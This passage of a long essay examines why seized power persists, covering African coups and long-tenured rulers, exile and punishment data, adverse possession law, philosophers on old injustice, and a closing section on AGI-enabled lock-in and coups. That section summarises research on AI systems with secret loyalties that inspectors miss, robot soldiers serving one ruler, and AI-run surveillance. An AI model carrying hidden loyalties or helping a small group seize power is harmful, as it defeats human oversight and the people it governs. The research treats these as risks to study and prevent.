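CFR, an American foreign-policy institute, counted five African heads of state in 2025 who had each been in power for more than thirty years. One of them, Teodoro Obiang of Equatorial Guinea, overthrew his uncle in 1979. Such long tenures suggest, but don't prove, that a ruler who survives the first few years becomes harder to remove with each further year.

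But the weak rulers have gone by then, like the easy territorial disputes, so the average risk would fall even if no ruler's position had improved.

Zhu finds that leaders who came in by coup lasted about 5.4 years on average, while leaders who carried out an autocoup, using unconstitutional means to stay in office, lasted about 10.8 years after doing so. Zhu argues that an autocoup looks more lawful and disrupts less, since the leader can work through a referendum or a friendly court. That may be true, but the comparison is uneven because a leader who stages an autocoup has already shown that he can hold office, while a coup leader may be in his first week. Zhu also counts only takeovers that lasted at least six months, which leaves out the quickest failures of both kinds.

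A fairer test would compare rulers who survived equally bad crises, such as a lost war or a collapse in export prices. If time in office itself entrenches rulers, those who have held office longer should still be safer from removal. If they are not, surviving the crisis probably revealed how strong they already were.

In Sudduth and Bell's results, leaders who had overthrown the old regime faced less risk of removal by their own insiders the longer they stayed. Svolik would expect this, although sorting could produce the same pattern. The risk from outsiders, such as rebels and protesters, started low and rose. Sorting can't easily explain a rise, because the departure of weak rulers pushes the average risk down, so these rulers' position must have been getting worse in some way. Sudduth and Bell suggest that rivals learn less about a ruler's strength from a victory as it recedes into the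 past, and that rulers replace the supporters who won it. Omar al-Bashir, for example, took power in Sudan with the help of Islamists and later jailed their leader, Hassan al-Turabi.

### What it costs to leave

Goemans (2008), in *Which Way Out?*, used data on 2,130 leaders from 1919 to 2003 to record what happened to them in the year after they lost office. Exile, prison or death befell 8% of those who left under the normal rules, compared with 80% of those who left irregularly. Of the latter group, 41% went into exile, 22% went to prison and 18% died (the total differs because of rounding).

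If these rates applied whatever a leader's route to power, combining them with Zhu's figures on exits would give a leader who took power irregularly about a 45% chance of punishment within a year of leaving, against about 18% for one who came in under the rules. These estimates are rough because the two sets of figures cover different years. The gap could also be partly due to what the leaders had done, since a ruler with many victims is less likely to leave quietly and more likely to be punished afterwards. The one-year limit also leaves out later punishment. Pinochet handed over the presidency in 1990 and was living undisturbed a year later, but British police arrested him in London in 1998.

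Leaders' chances of avoiding exile, prison and death also depend on who succeeds them. Geddes and colleagues calculated how often former autocrats avoided all three when their regimes fell.

| Old regime | New autocracy follows | Democracy follows |
|---|---|---|
| Dominant party | 36% | 80% |
| Military | 37% | 63% |
| One-man rule | 16% | 36% |

Democracy is safer for all three, perhaps because an elected government has less to fear from the man it replaced. But a dictator who ruled alone is still more likely than not to suffer under it. Geddes and colleagues point out that he leaves behind no strong party or professional army that could hold the new government to a promise of immunity. He made this commitment problem worse by weakening every institution that might have challenged him.

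Rulers who lost power used to be able to retire abroad. Krcmaric (2018), in *Should I Stay or Should I Go? Leaders, Exile, and the Dilemmas of International Justice*, notes that Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines retired to Hawaii, Jean-Claude Duvalier of Haiti to the French Riviera and Idi Amin of Uganda to a villa in Saudi Arabia. Leaders who had presided over atrocities then went into exile at almost the same rate as other leaders, but Krcmaric finds that they are now about six times less likely to flee abroad.

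Krcmaric thinks the prospect of an international trial explains the change. In an earlier paper, *The Price of Justice*, he treats Pinochet's arrest as the moment other rulers learned they might not be safe abroad. The case of Charles Taylor of Liberia gave them another reason to doubt that exile would protect them. Taylor resigned in 2003 and moved to Nigeria, which had offered him refuge. In 2006 Nigeria agreed to give him up, and an international court later sentenced him to 50 years in prison.

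Fear of prosecution may therefore keep a guilty ruler fighting when he would once have retired. Krcmaric argues that the same fear should also discourage rulers from ordering atrocities, since doing so closes off their escape. This deterrent effect is harder to observe, because nobody can list the massacres that rulers decided against. Some rulers still escape into exile. Bashar al-Assad fled Syria for Moscow in December 2024, and Good Authority's *Is exile a dead end* (2026) cites a report that he spends his time there on fine dining and video games. He needed a host with no interest in handing him over, and most fallen rulers have fewer such hosts to choose from.

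Some rulers protect themselves by writing the next constitution before they leave power. In *Dealing with Dictators*, Albertus and Menaldo (2014) examined democratic transitions from 1875 to 2004 and found that dictators who left their own constitution in force were less likely to suffer severe punishment. A dictator strong enough to impose a constitution might have been safe without one, so Albertus and Menaldo used instrumental variables to try to isolate variation in the constitutions that was unrelated to the dictators' likely fate.

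Chile is an example of such a bargain. Under the 1980 constitution, Pinochet remained head of the army until 1998, and the elected president could not dismiss him. He then became a senator for life. The centre-left parties won 22 of the 38 elected Senate seats in 1989, but nine more senators were appointed, so those parties held only 22 of 47 seats. Unlike Acemoglu and Robinson's landowners, who had to keep buying their influence over a democracy, Pinochet's side had its influence written into law. Chile did not abolish the appointed seats until 2005.

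So the bargain that gets a ruler to leave also preserves some of what he took. Chileans may still have been better off with the bargain than with several more years of dictatorship. But the date of the handover alone is misleading, because a good deal of Pinochet's power lasted for another fifteen years after 1990.

### The African coups since 2020

Soldiers who seized power in Africa after the Cold War often gave it back, at least formally. The coup researcher Jonathan Powell (2024) writes in *The return of military regimes* that in as many as half the cases between 1990 and 2017, the country counted as a democracy within three years. Coup leaders sometimes won the elections that followed, but they seemed to think they had to leave office first. Powell wrote in November 2024 that none had left since 2021.

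| Country | Seized | Promised handover | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mali | August 2020, again May 2021 | February 2022 | Assimi Goïta got a renewable five-year term without an election in July 2025 |
| Guinea | September 2021 | December 2024 | Mamady Doumbouya won an election in December 2025 |
| Burkina Faso | January 2022, again September 2022 | July 2024 | Ibrahim Traoré extended military rule by five years in May 2024 |
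| Niger | July 2023 | Within three years | Abdourahamane Tiani began a five-year term in March 2025 |
| Gabon | August 2023 | August 2025 | Brice Oligui Nguema won an election in April 2025 |

Each junta began by promising to give up power. The promise made the seizure look temporary and gave other governments something to negotiate. In January 2022, after Mali's junta proposed to stay for up to five more years, the West African bloc ECOWAS closed its members' borders with Mali and froze the state's assets at the regional central bank. It lifted the economic sanctions that July, when the junta offered to hand over power by March 2024. By then the dispute was about the election date, and hardly anyone was asking the soldiers to leave at once. In September 2023 the junta postponed the election, and in 2025 it dissolved every political party.

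The same thing happened faster in Niger. ECOWAS gave the generals a week to reinstate the elected president, Mohamed Bazoum, and threatened to use force, but never did. In February 2024, while the generals were still holding him, it lifted most of its sanctions on humanitarian grounds. By then, less than seven months after the coup, it was asking for his release and a timetable for the transition, and no longer for his reinstatement. The three years that Tiani, the junta's leader, first mentioned ran out in August 2026, but the charter he adopted in 2025 lets him stay in power until 2030.

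Noon Post, a commentary site, reports that Guinea's officers justified their coup partly by citing President Alpha Condé's decision to override term limits. Their transitional charter barred members of the junta from standing in the next elections. In September 2025 a new constitution replaced the charter and left out the ban, and Doumbouya then stood for president and won. Critics of the coup now had to explain their objection to an elected president.

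The African Union bars coup leaders from running in the elections that are supposed to end their rule. The Institute for Security Studies, an African research organisation, notes that Oligui Nguema broke this rule in Gabon. He won about 95% of the vote. The African Union had suspended Gabon after the coup but readmitted it within three weeks of the election.

Rulers who seize office can win acceptance at home without winning it abroad, or the reverse. Crowds in Niger cheered the coup while neighbouring countries were threatening to invade. Niger, Mali and Burkina Faso announced in January 2024 that they were leaving ECOWAS and left a year later, so the bloc's disapproval no longer mattered much. Other governments may have readmitted Gabon simply because they wanted normal relations with whoever was in charge, so their decision is weak evidence of what the Gabonese thought.

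The crowds are also easy to misread. Yekple and Mitkov (2026), in *Why African Publics Turn to Military Coups*, argue that people want the generals to remove bad leaders and then return to barracks. Someone who danced in the street on the first day may have been celebrating the end of the old president. The election results are weak evidence of whether that person accepts the new ruler five years later. In Guinea, for example, the best-known opposition leader, Cellou Dalein Diallo, was in exile when Doumbouya won.

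Laurin's experiments suggest that people would warm to a junta once it looks permanent. To test this, researchers would have to ask the same people about the junta before and after it missed a deadline for handing over power. Those people would also need to feel safe enough to answer honestly, which would be hard in Burkina Faso, where the junta has conscripted some of its critics and sent them to the front.

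General Horta Inta-A Na Man took power in Guinea-Bissau in November 2025, and the next elections are due in December 2026. If he stands, the African Union will have to decide whether its rule against coup leaders standing for election still applies after the Gabon case.

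## When law and moral philosophy accept old possession

Japan has maintained its claim to the Kurils for eighty years, but a private landowner who waited that long to sue would probably have lost the land. Most legal systems have limitation periods, which are deadlines for bringing a case to court. If an English lender misses the deadline, the borrower still owes the money, but no court will make him pay it. Missing the deadline has a greater effect with land, because the person occupying it can become its owner. Gaining a right through long possession is called prescription, and lawyers call the English rules for squatters adverse possession.

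### What a squatter has to prove

HM Land Registry's *Practice guide 4* sets out the requirements for adverse possession in England and Wales. A squatter needs factual possession, meaning exclusive physical control of the kind an owner would exercise. Fencing open ground is strong evidence of it. The squatter must also intend to possess the land, which means intending to keep everyone else out as far as possible, including the owner. Someone who only drives across a field every day has probably not shown that intention. Finally, the owner must not have consented, so a tenant does not become a squatter just by staying a long time.

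According to Estates Gazette's *Squatter's intentions need not be hostile*, a squatter does not have to believe that the land is his, because his ideas about his legal relationship with the owner are irrelevant. The faction would therefore pass the test on control, intention and lack of consent, even though it knows it stole the port. The time requirement would be harder to meet. A squatter on English land can usually apply to own it after ten years, but on foreshore belonging to the Crown he needs sixty, so a faction that had held docks there for thirty years would need another thirty.

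Some owners get extra protection because they could not have acted. A squatter cannot apply while the registered owner is held in enemy territory or is unable to make the necessary decisions because of a mental disability. Delay counts against an owner mainly on the assumption that he could have gone to court. A government facing armed men who ignore its judges is therefore in a different position from a landowner who neglected to sue.

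### The Pye case

J A Pye (Oxford) Ltd, the company in the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of J.A. Pye (Oxford) Ltd* (2007), was a landowner of the second sort. It owned 23 hectares of farmland in Berkshire, which it hoped to develop. Its neighbours, the Grahams, had an agreement to graze the land until the end of 1983. Pye told them to leave and refused to renew the agreement, fearing that grazing would hurt its chances of planning permission.

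The Grahams stayed on the land, and in June 1984 Pye sold them the standing grass for £1,100. They finished cutting it in August. They later wrote to ask for another cut or a new grazing agreement, but Pye never replied, so they went on farming without permission. Adverse possession began in September 1984, and the twelve years that the law then required ended in September 1996. Pye first went to court in April 1998. Suing for the land before the deadline would have stopped the twelve-year period from running. Pye could also have asked for rent, which the Grahams would happily have paid.

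The High Court ruled for the Grahams in 2000. The Court of Appeal reversed the decision, holding that the Grahams had not intended to possess the land, but the House of Lords restored the High Court's ruling in 2002. The Lords reasoned that someone can be willing to pay the owner if asked and still possess the land in the meantime.

Several of the judges disliked the result. Mr Justice Neuberger, who ruled for the Grahams at trial, called it "illogical and disproportionate" to take land from an owner who had merely been slow. Lord Bingham thought the Grahams had behaved honourably but could not see why they should get valuable land for nothing when the register showed who owned it.

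Pye then argued that the United Kingdom had violated its right to property. It put its loss at over £10 million, while the government valued the land at £785,000 in 1996 and £2.5 million in 2002. A chamber of the European Court agreed with Pye by four votes to three, but in 2007 the Grand Chamber ruled against it by ten to seven. The majority treated the law as a control on the use of land, not a confiscation that would normally require compensation. Pye had bought land under long-standing rules and could have protected itself with very little effort. Five of the dissenting judges objected that nobody had been obliged to warn Pye that it was about to lose its land.

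Parliament had by then dealt with that complaint for future cases. Under the Land Registration Act 2002, a squatter on registered land can apply to become the owner after ten years, and the Land Registry notifies the existing owner. If the owner objects, the application normally fails, and the owner has two years to evict the squatter or reach an agreement. A squatter who is still there after that can usually become the owner. A deliberate squatter can therefore now gain the land only if the owner does not respond to the notice, or objects but takes no further action.

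One exception protects people who make an honest mistake about a boundary. In *Brown v Ridley*, a couple in County Durham had built part of a house on a strip of their neighbour's land, misled by a previous owner's fence and hedge. They had reasonably believed for more than ten years that the strip was theirs, but stopped believing this about 21 months before they applied for title. The UK Supreme Court's *Press Summary of Brown v Ridley and another* (2025) explains that any ten years of reasonable belief during their possession was enough. Otherwise they would have had to apply as soon as they had doubts, which the judges thought would only encourage quarrels between neighbours.

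### Buyers of stolen goods

The Grahams dealt with the owner directly, but an art thief has often sold the painting to an unsuspecting buyer and disappeared, leaving two innocent people claiming it. English courts normally favour the original owner, because a thief cannot transfer ownership he never had. In Italy, an honest buyer can become the owner on delivery. France gives the owner three years to reclaim stolen goods, but he must refund the price if the buyer got them at a market or from a dealer in such goods.

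These rules differ partly because lawmakers disagree about whether buyers or owners should have to be more careful. Suppose one painting in ten on the market is stolen and courts always return stolen paintings to their owners. A sensible buyer will pay no more than 90 for a painting that would otherwise be worth 100, unless someone first checks its history. If courts always protect honest buyers instead, the discount disappears and there is little reason to check. This makes trade easier, but it also makes stolen paintings easier to sell, so owners have to rely more on preventing theft, for example with better locks.

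A thief can also sell stolen goods in a country whose law favours the buyer. In *Winkworth v Christie's*, an English case of 1980, thieves took works of art from a house in England and an Italian collector bought them in Italy. When he sent them to London for auction, the English judge applied Italian law to his purchase, and the original owner lost.

English law is harder on a thief than on a squatter. A thief never gains title to stolen goods, however long he keeps them, but the owner loses title six years after an honest person buys them. This makes some sense, because a stolen painting is easier to hide than an occupied field. Still, it is odd that a squatter who knowingly takes someone else's land can become its owner when a thief cannot become the owner of what he steals.

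### Reasons that a wrongdoer can use

In 1998 England's Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, listed four common reasons for allowing adverse possession. Old claims are hard to judge fairly because evidence disappears. Land becomes difficult to sell if its legal owner has vanished. Someone who occupies the wrong plot by mistake may have spent money on it. And buyers can check a seller's title more cheaply if they only need to go back a limited number of years. In the Pye case the British government added that a deadline for reclaiming land encourages owners to use it.

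Most of these reasons can help a deliberate wrongdoer. The faction could burn the harbour authority's records and then complain that nobody can prove who owned what. It could choose a neglected dock so that it looked like the better user. It could sell leases quickly so that returning the port would upset hundreds of merchants. The problem for the merchants is real, but a court could protect their leases without letting the faction keep the port.

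The argument from lost evidence also doesn't help a holder when everyone agrees on the facts, as they largely did about the Grahams. Certainty is a weaker reason for accepting old possession where a reliable register exists, which is why the Law Commission wanted to restrict adverse possession of registered land. Only the argument about mistaken spending clearly excludes someone who knew the property wasn't his.

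Other legal systems make more of that distinction. In France, a person who buys land in good faith from someone who did not own it can acquire it in ten years, while other possessors need thirty. Possession that depends on violence does not count until the violence has stopped, so the faction could start its thirty years once it no longer needed violence to keep control. Roman law was stricter and would never have let the faction start counting, since even an honest buyer could not gain stolen or violently seized property by long possession unless it had first gone back to its owner.

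In England, Parliament made squatting in a residential building a crime in 2012, but in 2015 the Court of Appeal held that the crime did not prevent a squatter from claiming ownership of a house.

### Governments that began in force

Courts usually cannot rule on how a government began, so philosophers have argued about it instead. Hume's essay "Of the Original Contract" (1748) attacked the theory that people must obey a government because they or their ancestors once agreed to. He claimed that almost every government on record began in usurpation or conquest. Even in the Revolution of 1688, by his count, a majority among seven hundred people made the choice for nearly ten million. He also rejected the idea that people consent by staying where they are, because a poor labourer who speaks no foreign language can hardly leave. Hume compared him to a man carried onto a ship asleep, who does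 not accept the captain's authority by staying aboard when he could leave only by jumping into the sea.

Hume thought that time brings a kind of consent. People first submit to a conqueror because they have to. Later generations get used to his family, suppose that it has gained a title by ruling for so long, and so consent willingly. But if they consent only because they think the family already has a title, their consent can't be what created that title.

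Hume's reason for obedience was that society could not survive without government. This applies even to a usurper in his first month if he keeps order, so the passage of time mainly adds agreement about whom to obey. Hume also said that the ownership of any house or field, traced back far enough, must at some time have involved fraud or injustice. That is a good argument against demanding a spotless history from every owner, but a much weaker defence of a theft whose victims are still alive and asking for their land.

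Edmund Burke, the Irish-born politician and critic of the French Revolution, gave the passage of time more weight. In a speech of 1782 he called prescription, or long possession, the most solid title to both property and government. He thought an institution that had lasted for generations had been tested in ways that no reformer's plan had. He also feared that no owner would be safe if a state could investigate how every estate began, and he condemned the French confiscation of Church land on those grounds.

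In 1796 Burke mocked the Duke of Bedford, whose family owed much of its wealth to Henry VIII's grants, including former monastic land, but he still thought prescription protected the Duke's estates. He complained that French theorists saw very old possession as just a longer, and therefore worse, injustice.

Burke never said how long possession had to last before it gave secure title. If long possession protected the Duke, it would eventually protect the grandchildren of those who bought French Church land too, although Burke thought the confiscation was robbery. His doctrine gives people a strong reason to resist a seizure early, but it doesn't help those who were too weak to resist until the seizure was old.

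### Nozick on putting wrongs right

The American philosopher Robert Nozick, by contrast, held that a bad title stays bad however old it is. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he argued that people are entitled to what they fairly acquired when nobody owned it, or received through a voluntary transfer from someone entitled to it. If anyone in the chain stole it, Nozick's principle of rectification requires an estimate of who would have had what without the injustice, or of the probabilities if several outcomes were possible.

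The port is worth 1,000. If there was a 60% chance that the harbour authority would still have owned it and a 40% chance that it would have gone bankrupt, one version of the principle would give the authority 600. But nobody could defend those percentages after thirty years. Nozick asked how far back such an inquiry should go and did not settle on an answer.

Nozick is famous for opposing redistribution, but as the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron notes in *Supersession* (2022), he said that nobody could use his theory to condemn a particular welfare payment unless rectifying past injustice clearly could not justify it. A holder who cites Nozick against giving anything back therefore has to show that his own title does not rest on past injustice.

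Waldron objects to rectification because what would have happened without the injustice often depends on free choices. The harbour authority might have sold the port, or lost it through a reckless loan. Waldron doubts that even a very good guess about what it would have decided should have the authority of an actual decision.

### Waldron on changed circumstances

Waldron's own view, in "Superseding Historic Injustice" (1992), mainly concerned the land that European settlers took from indigenous peoples, including the Maori of New Zealand. He argued that a change in circumstances, rather than the passage of a certain amount of time, can make an unjust holding just, because what people may justly keep depends on the circumstances.

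Waldron's main example has two groups on a dry plain, each with its own waterhole. One group has enough water but forces its way into the other's waterhole anyway, which is plainly unjust. Then a drought dries up every waterhole except the invaded one. Waldron says that even if there had been no invasion, the owners would now have to share with neighbours who would otherwise die of thirst. He concludes that the invaders are now entitled to some of the water and that the earlier injustice has been superseded.

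He also thinks that claims to particular things can fade. If people deserve control of land because they have built their lives around it, their claim is strongest just after they lose it. After several generations, the land may no longer be part of their daily lives, while other people have built theirs on it. This argument is riskier than the waterhole one, because the taker makes the owners' claim fade by keeping them away. It also doesn't work well for peoples who have stayed connected to their land despite being kept off it.

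An obvious objection to accepting old possession is that it rewards holding on to what was taken. Waldron answered in 1992 that the invaders gain nothing from having invaded, since the owners would have had to share after the drought anyway. That works for a drought nobody caused, but not when the holder creates the need. Suppose a state seizes an empty valley and moves 50,000 people there, who have children and build towns. After forty years, expelling them might be a serious injustice, but they would never have needed the valley if the state had not taken it.

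In *Settlement, Return, and the Supersession Thesis* (2004), Waldron considered harder cases of this kind, including Israeli settlements in the Occupied Territories. He accepted that his thesis could tempt people to do wrong, but replied that philosophers should not pretend it is false to discourage them. That is a fair point about whether the thesis is true, but a government choosing a policy also has to consider whether it will encourage other states to seize territory.

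The argument may also support less than the holder wants. The philosopher Julio Montero objects that thirsty neighbours may be entitled to use the water without coming to own the waterhole, and might have to leave if a new waterhole appeared. At the port, the town's need for a harbour would be a reason to let its ships in and perhaps to keep the dockworkers in their jobs, but it would not show that the faction should collect the dues. In the valley, the children's need for homes does not settle which state should govern them.

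Patton argues in *Historic Injustice and the Possibility of Supersession* that Waldron has shown only that unjust holdings can become just in limited circumstances, and that it is unclear whether the colonisation of Australia meets the conditions. A rich country with plenty of land looks very different from a plain with one waterhole. Waldron can accept this and keep his thesis, but he then needs evidence about each place before saying that a claim has lapsed there.

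### Claims based on failure to repair

Other critics say that the wrong continues into the present. If someone takes a bicycle on Monday and still has it on Friday, he is wronging the owner on Friday too. The philosophers Bernard Boxill and George Sher have developed a version of this argument that covers descendants. Suppose the faction dismissed a harbour clerk and never compensated him, so his daughter grew up poorer. She can complain about the failure to compensate him during her own lifetime, even though she was born after he lost his job.

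Waldron agrees that keeping stolen land is a further wrong to its owner for as long as the land should be returned, but he disputes whether it still should be. If the drought has given the invaders a right to share the water, they do no further wrong by drinking it. So a critic who appeals to the continuing failure to return land has to show that justice still requires its return.

The argument is stronger when it concerns compensation. *Supersession, Reparations, and Restitution* (Harrison, 2021) separates the claim to get a thing back from the claim to reparation for the wrong of taking it. A new drought may affect who should have the waterhole, but it does not make up for the invasion. In his 2022 reply, Waldron accepts that supersession does not cancel compensation for the original wrong. He adds that more compensation can become due for each period in which the dispossession continued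 unjustly, plus something like interest on any unpaid amount.

Suppose the faction wrongly took 100 a year from the port for twenty years, and circumstances then changed so completely that it no longer had to give the port back. It would still owe 2,000 for those years, plus damages for the seizure itself. At 3% interest, the 2,000 alone would grow to about 2,690 after ten more years. This debt largely answers the complaint that Waldron's view rewards holding on, but only if somebody can make the faction pay, and his critics worry most about holders whom nobody can sue.

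Waldron also says that supersession can be a matter of degree, so a group might recover part of its land and share the rest. He resists the idea that former wrongdoers must always get a smaller share than equally needy people who did nothing wrong. In his view, they answer for the wrong separately.

### Leaving a holder in place

People who agree that the faction should keep the port may be agreeing to different things. Some may think only that an attack would kill too many people. Cardinal Pole accepted the buyers of English abbey land in roughly this spirit, without approving of what Henry VIII had done. Accepting a holding to keep the peace leaves the original owner's claim intact, so if the faction's guards left, the government could fairly take the port back.

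Others may judge that the government's claim has lapsed, perhaps because so many people now depend on the present arrangement. The government would then have no right to the port even if it could recover it peacefully, though the faction might still owe the government money for the earlier years. The judges who gave the Grahams their field made a legal judgement of this kind, while openly calling the result unjust.

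A few people may say the seizure was never wrong, for instance because the harbour authority had stolen the docks from the fishing villages. They need evidence about what happened before and during the seizure. If they are right, the faction does not owe the government money or an apology, though it may owe the villages both.

When a government signs a truce with a faction that has seized valuable resources, the truce should state that the government has not given up its claim to them. Otherwise, once the people who agreed to it have died, the truce can easily be mistaken for giving up the claim, and the faction's descendants will cite the signature as proof that nothing was stolen.

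## Arguments about how advanced AI would change persistence

The legal and moral arguments about old possession are based on the assumption that circumstances keep changing. Holders die, their heirs quarrel, and a claimant who waits long enough may get another chance. Several researchers argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could end this pattern, so that whoever held power soon after it arrived might keep it for as long as they liked.

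These arguments rely on scenario analysis. No ruler has governed with AGI, because nobody has built AI that can do every task as well and as cheaply as a person. Researchers can show that an outcome is possible under certain assumptions, but they have no past cases from which to estimate how often it would happen.

### What has ended seized control so far

People who seized control have usually lost it because they died, their subordinates turned on them, the workers and taxpayers they relied on stopped cooperating, an outside power removed them, or a new technology changed who was strong. AGI might weaken all five of these checks.

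When a dictator dies, his successor may want something different. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, cites the economist Bryan Caplan's view that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. Medicine developed with AGI might stop people ageing, and AI systems don't age. MacAskill imagines Stalin training an AI to imitate him closely, then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies.

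Ending old age might change little by itself. Finnveden and colleagues mention an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, who found that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer if nobody aged. The other ways rulers lose power may explain why. If a ruler has a 2% chance each year of dying naturally and a 10% chance of falling to a coup, he lasts about eight years on average. Without natural death he would last ten years, and without coups he would last fifty. Without either, nothing in the example would ever remove him, so each change matters most if the others happen too.

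Disloyal subordinates are a bigger danger to most rulers, as Madagascar's president found when the elite unit that had helped to install him changed sides. If AI systems built to obey the regime did the work of soldiers and police, there would be no troops or officers to change sides, and rebels would face forces that stayed loyal.

Rulers also need many people to keep things running. *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million. People whose work is needed can refuse to do it, as freed people in the American South did when they held out for better terms. Governments also gain from keeping citizens healthy and content, because they then produce more, pay more tax and rebel less. If AI systems did most of the work and their owners paid most of the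 tax, a government would lose that reason to look after people, and a general strike would do it little harm.

Foreign armies ended Japan's hold on Manchuria and, after 12 years, Nazi rule in Germany. They could not do the same to a world government, or to a country so far ahead that no coalition could fight it. Outsiders can also weaken a regime by example. Caplan thinks Soviet party members lost faith partly because they could see that people elsewhere were richer and happier, a comparison that would be impossible under a world government.

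New technology has upset old arrangements, as when the printing press helped Protestantism to spread. AGI would probably speed up such upheavals at first, but Finnveden and colleagues expect them to stop once there are no major technologies left to invent. They think a dominant holder would be safe even before then, because no single invention is likely to let a powerless group defeat it.

### The lock-in argument

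Finnveden and colleagues argue from these points that AGI would make it feasible for an institution to pursue almost any goal for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

The first premise is that an institution could store its goals without losing any detail. Writing does this poorly, since nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a dilemma that a new technology has created. A stored AI system could answer such questions, as could a digital copy of a human mind if anyone learns to make one. Copying errors are easy to control. If each copy of a file has a 1% chance of having the wrong digit in a given place, the majority of three copies is wrong about once in 3,400 times, and the majority of five about once in 100,000. If copies were kept in many places, some would also survive any local disaster.

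The next premise is that AI systems would keep to those goals. Safe storage does not guarantee this, because a system that acts in the world has to learn, and learning may change its goals, as it does people's. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that the institution could regularly reset its systems to a thoroughly tested version. It could start a fresh copy of the original to judge hard cases, which MacAskill compares to raising the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. Copies that had learned less could supervise those that had learned more. If some argument kept changing the systems' views, a cautious institution could prevent them from encountering it or, at the extreme, halt all progress in philosophy.

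Voting helps less with this problem than with copying errors, because errors in separate files are independent, while a thousand copies of one mind might all find the same bad argument convincing. Finnveden and colleagues propose giving the copies the evidence in different orders and treating disagreement as a warning. This would catch some cases, but not an argument that persuades every copy regardless of the order.

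The remaining premise, that nobody could disrupt the institution, applies only if most of the world's economic and military powers have agreed to set it up and armed it to defend itself, or if it has become dominant in some other way. Such an institution could afford to watch everybody. By the figures that Finnveden and colleagues use, computing power roughly equal to a human brain's cost about $10 an hour to rent in 2022, so using AI to watch one person day and night would have cost $87,600 a year. The price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 each decade, which would reduce that to between $290 and $14,600 ten years later. Finnveden and colleagues doubt that the institution would need to watch people so closely, as long as it could stop anyone from building weapons of mass destruction, raising a rival army or escaping into space. Natural disasters would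 threaten it less than they threaten people. Volcanic dust that hid the sun for years would ruin harvests, but AI systems could run on nuclear power.

Finnveden and colleagues consider the premises about storage and disruption solid. They are less sure that AI systems would keep to their goals, since nobody can list every way a mind might drift. They also stress that their argument is about what would be feasible if people with enough resources wanted it, not about what is likely. Perhaps hardly anyone would build an institution whose goals they could never change.

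A million years is also a very demanding standard. To have an even chance of lasting a century, a regime needs a yearly risk of collapse below about 0.7%. To have the same chance of lasting a million years, it needs a yearly risk below about one in 1.4 million. No historical record could confirm such a figure, so the case rests entirely on engineering arguments. But a much weaker conclusion would be enough to worry the victims of a seizure, because a regime that lasted three hundred years would seem permanent to them and their grandchildren.

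### From possible to likely

MacAskill argues that events in our lifetimes are fairly likely to have effects that last as long as civilisation does. He compares history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins but always leaves the ball in a single slot. If the comparison is fair, past upheaval is weak evidence that society will remain open to change.

A ruler could make a regime permanent in stages. A world government that made itself secure for ten years, for example, could use that time to develop the means of staying in power for another twenty, and use those twenty to secure the next forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

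Whether a regime could last indefinitely depends on how quickly its chance of failure shrinks from one stage to the next. If the chance stays at 10% per stage, the regime will eventually fall, though it has a 35% chance of getting through ten stages, which would take it past ten thousand years. If the chance starts at 10% and halves at each stage, the regime has about an 81% chance of never falling. MacAskill gives reasons to expect the chance of failure to shrink, such as better surveillance and forecasting, but he does not estimate how fast.

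Overall, he thinks the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly because of something other than human extinction or AI systems taking power. Variance measures how widely possible outcomes are spread around their average. If, to simplify, the future will be either excellent or worthless and the odds today are even, a fall of a third would mean that by 2100 a well-informed observer would typically put the odds at about 79 to 21 in favour of one outcome or the other.

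The figure is MacAskill's own judgement, and he does not derive it. It also covers events unrelated to seizing power, such as a fair agreement on who may settle which stars, so it is not an estimate of the chance that somebody will take control and keep it.

### Coups that need fewer people

Anyone seeking to lock in a regime would first have to take control of a country. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a very small group might do so, even in an established democracy. The paper assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as strategy and weapons design.

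"AI-Enabled Coups" identifies three dangers. A leader could staff an institution with AI systems loyal to him alone. Somebody could build AI systems with secret loyalties that inspectors fail to detect. Or a few people could have sole access to AI far better than anyone else's. The first two dangers depend on governments and armies giving AI systems important jobs.

Robot soldiers can become loyal to one person without anyone plotting it. In one example, an army rushes to buy robot soldiers because of tension with a rival power. The makers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which takes priority when the two conflict. The head of state then has soldiers who will carry out some illegal orders, whether or not he had planned to give any.

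In Svolik's account of dictatorship, allies protect themselves by being able to overthrow the ruler they installed. Davidson and colleagues point out that a ruler with enough AI workers could replace even his closest allies. Generals who understood this would have a good reason not to help a plotter take power, which might stop some coups while plotters still needed generals. But the generals might understand it too late, and a plotter who could use AI for everything would not need their help.

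### Concentration without a coup

Power could also concentrate without a coup. If AI systems replace most workers, income will shift from wages to the owners of capital, and capital is already in far fewer hands. 80,000 Hours describes a fictional scenario in which an AI company gets three of the nine seats on a council that directs American AI development. AI companies come to provide most federal tax revenue, while the company's systems draft the council's proposals and influence what people read about them. By 2035, the executives of the leading companies have no need to seize the council openly, though they could.

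This kind of control would be hard to contest because it has no starting date. The government at the port can name the day it lost the docks, but the Americans in the story never lose anything in particular on any one day. They therefore have no obvious baseline to return to, and the control would seem normal almost as soon as it was complete. People would also disagree about whether it was illegitimate, because many of the steps might be legal.

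MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, use a toy model to show how a small lead could widen. Take two economies that grow along the same path, with one of them a single period ahead. Under ordinary exponential growth, where an economy's size at time t is eᵗ, the leader is always e times as large, or about 2.7. But suppose growth itself speeds up, so that size is e to the power t². The ratio between the two is then

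e^((t + 1)² − t²) = e^(2t + 1)

The leader is about 20 times as large as its rival when t = 1 and about 150 times as large when t = 2, despite having done nothing better. The model leaves out copying. If the rival can copy the leader's inventions, it can move along the path faster than the leader did, and the gap may close.

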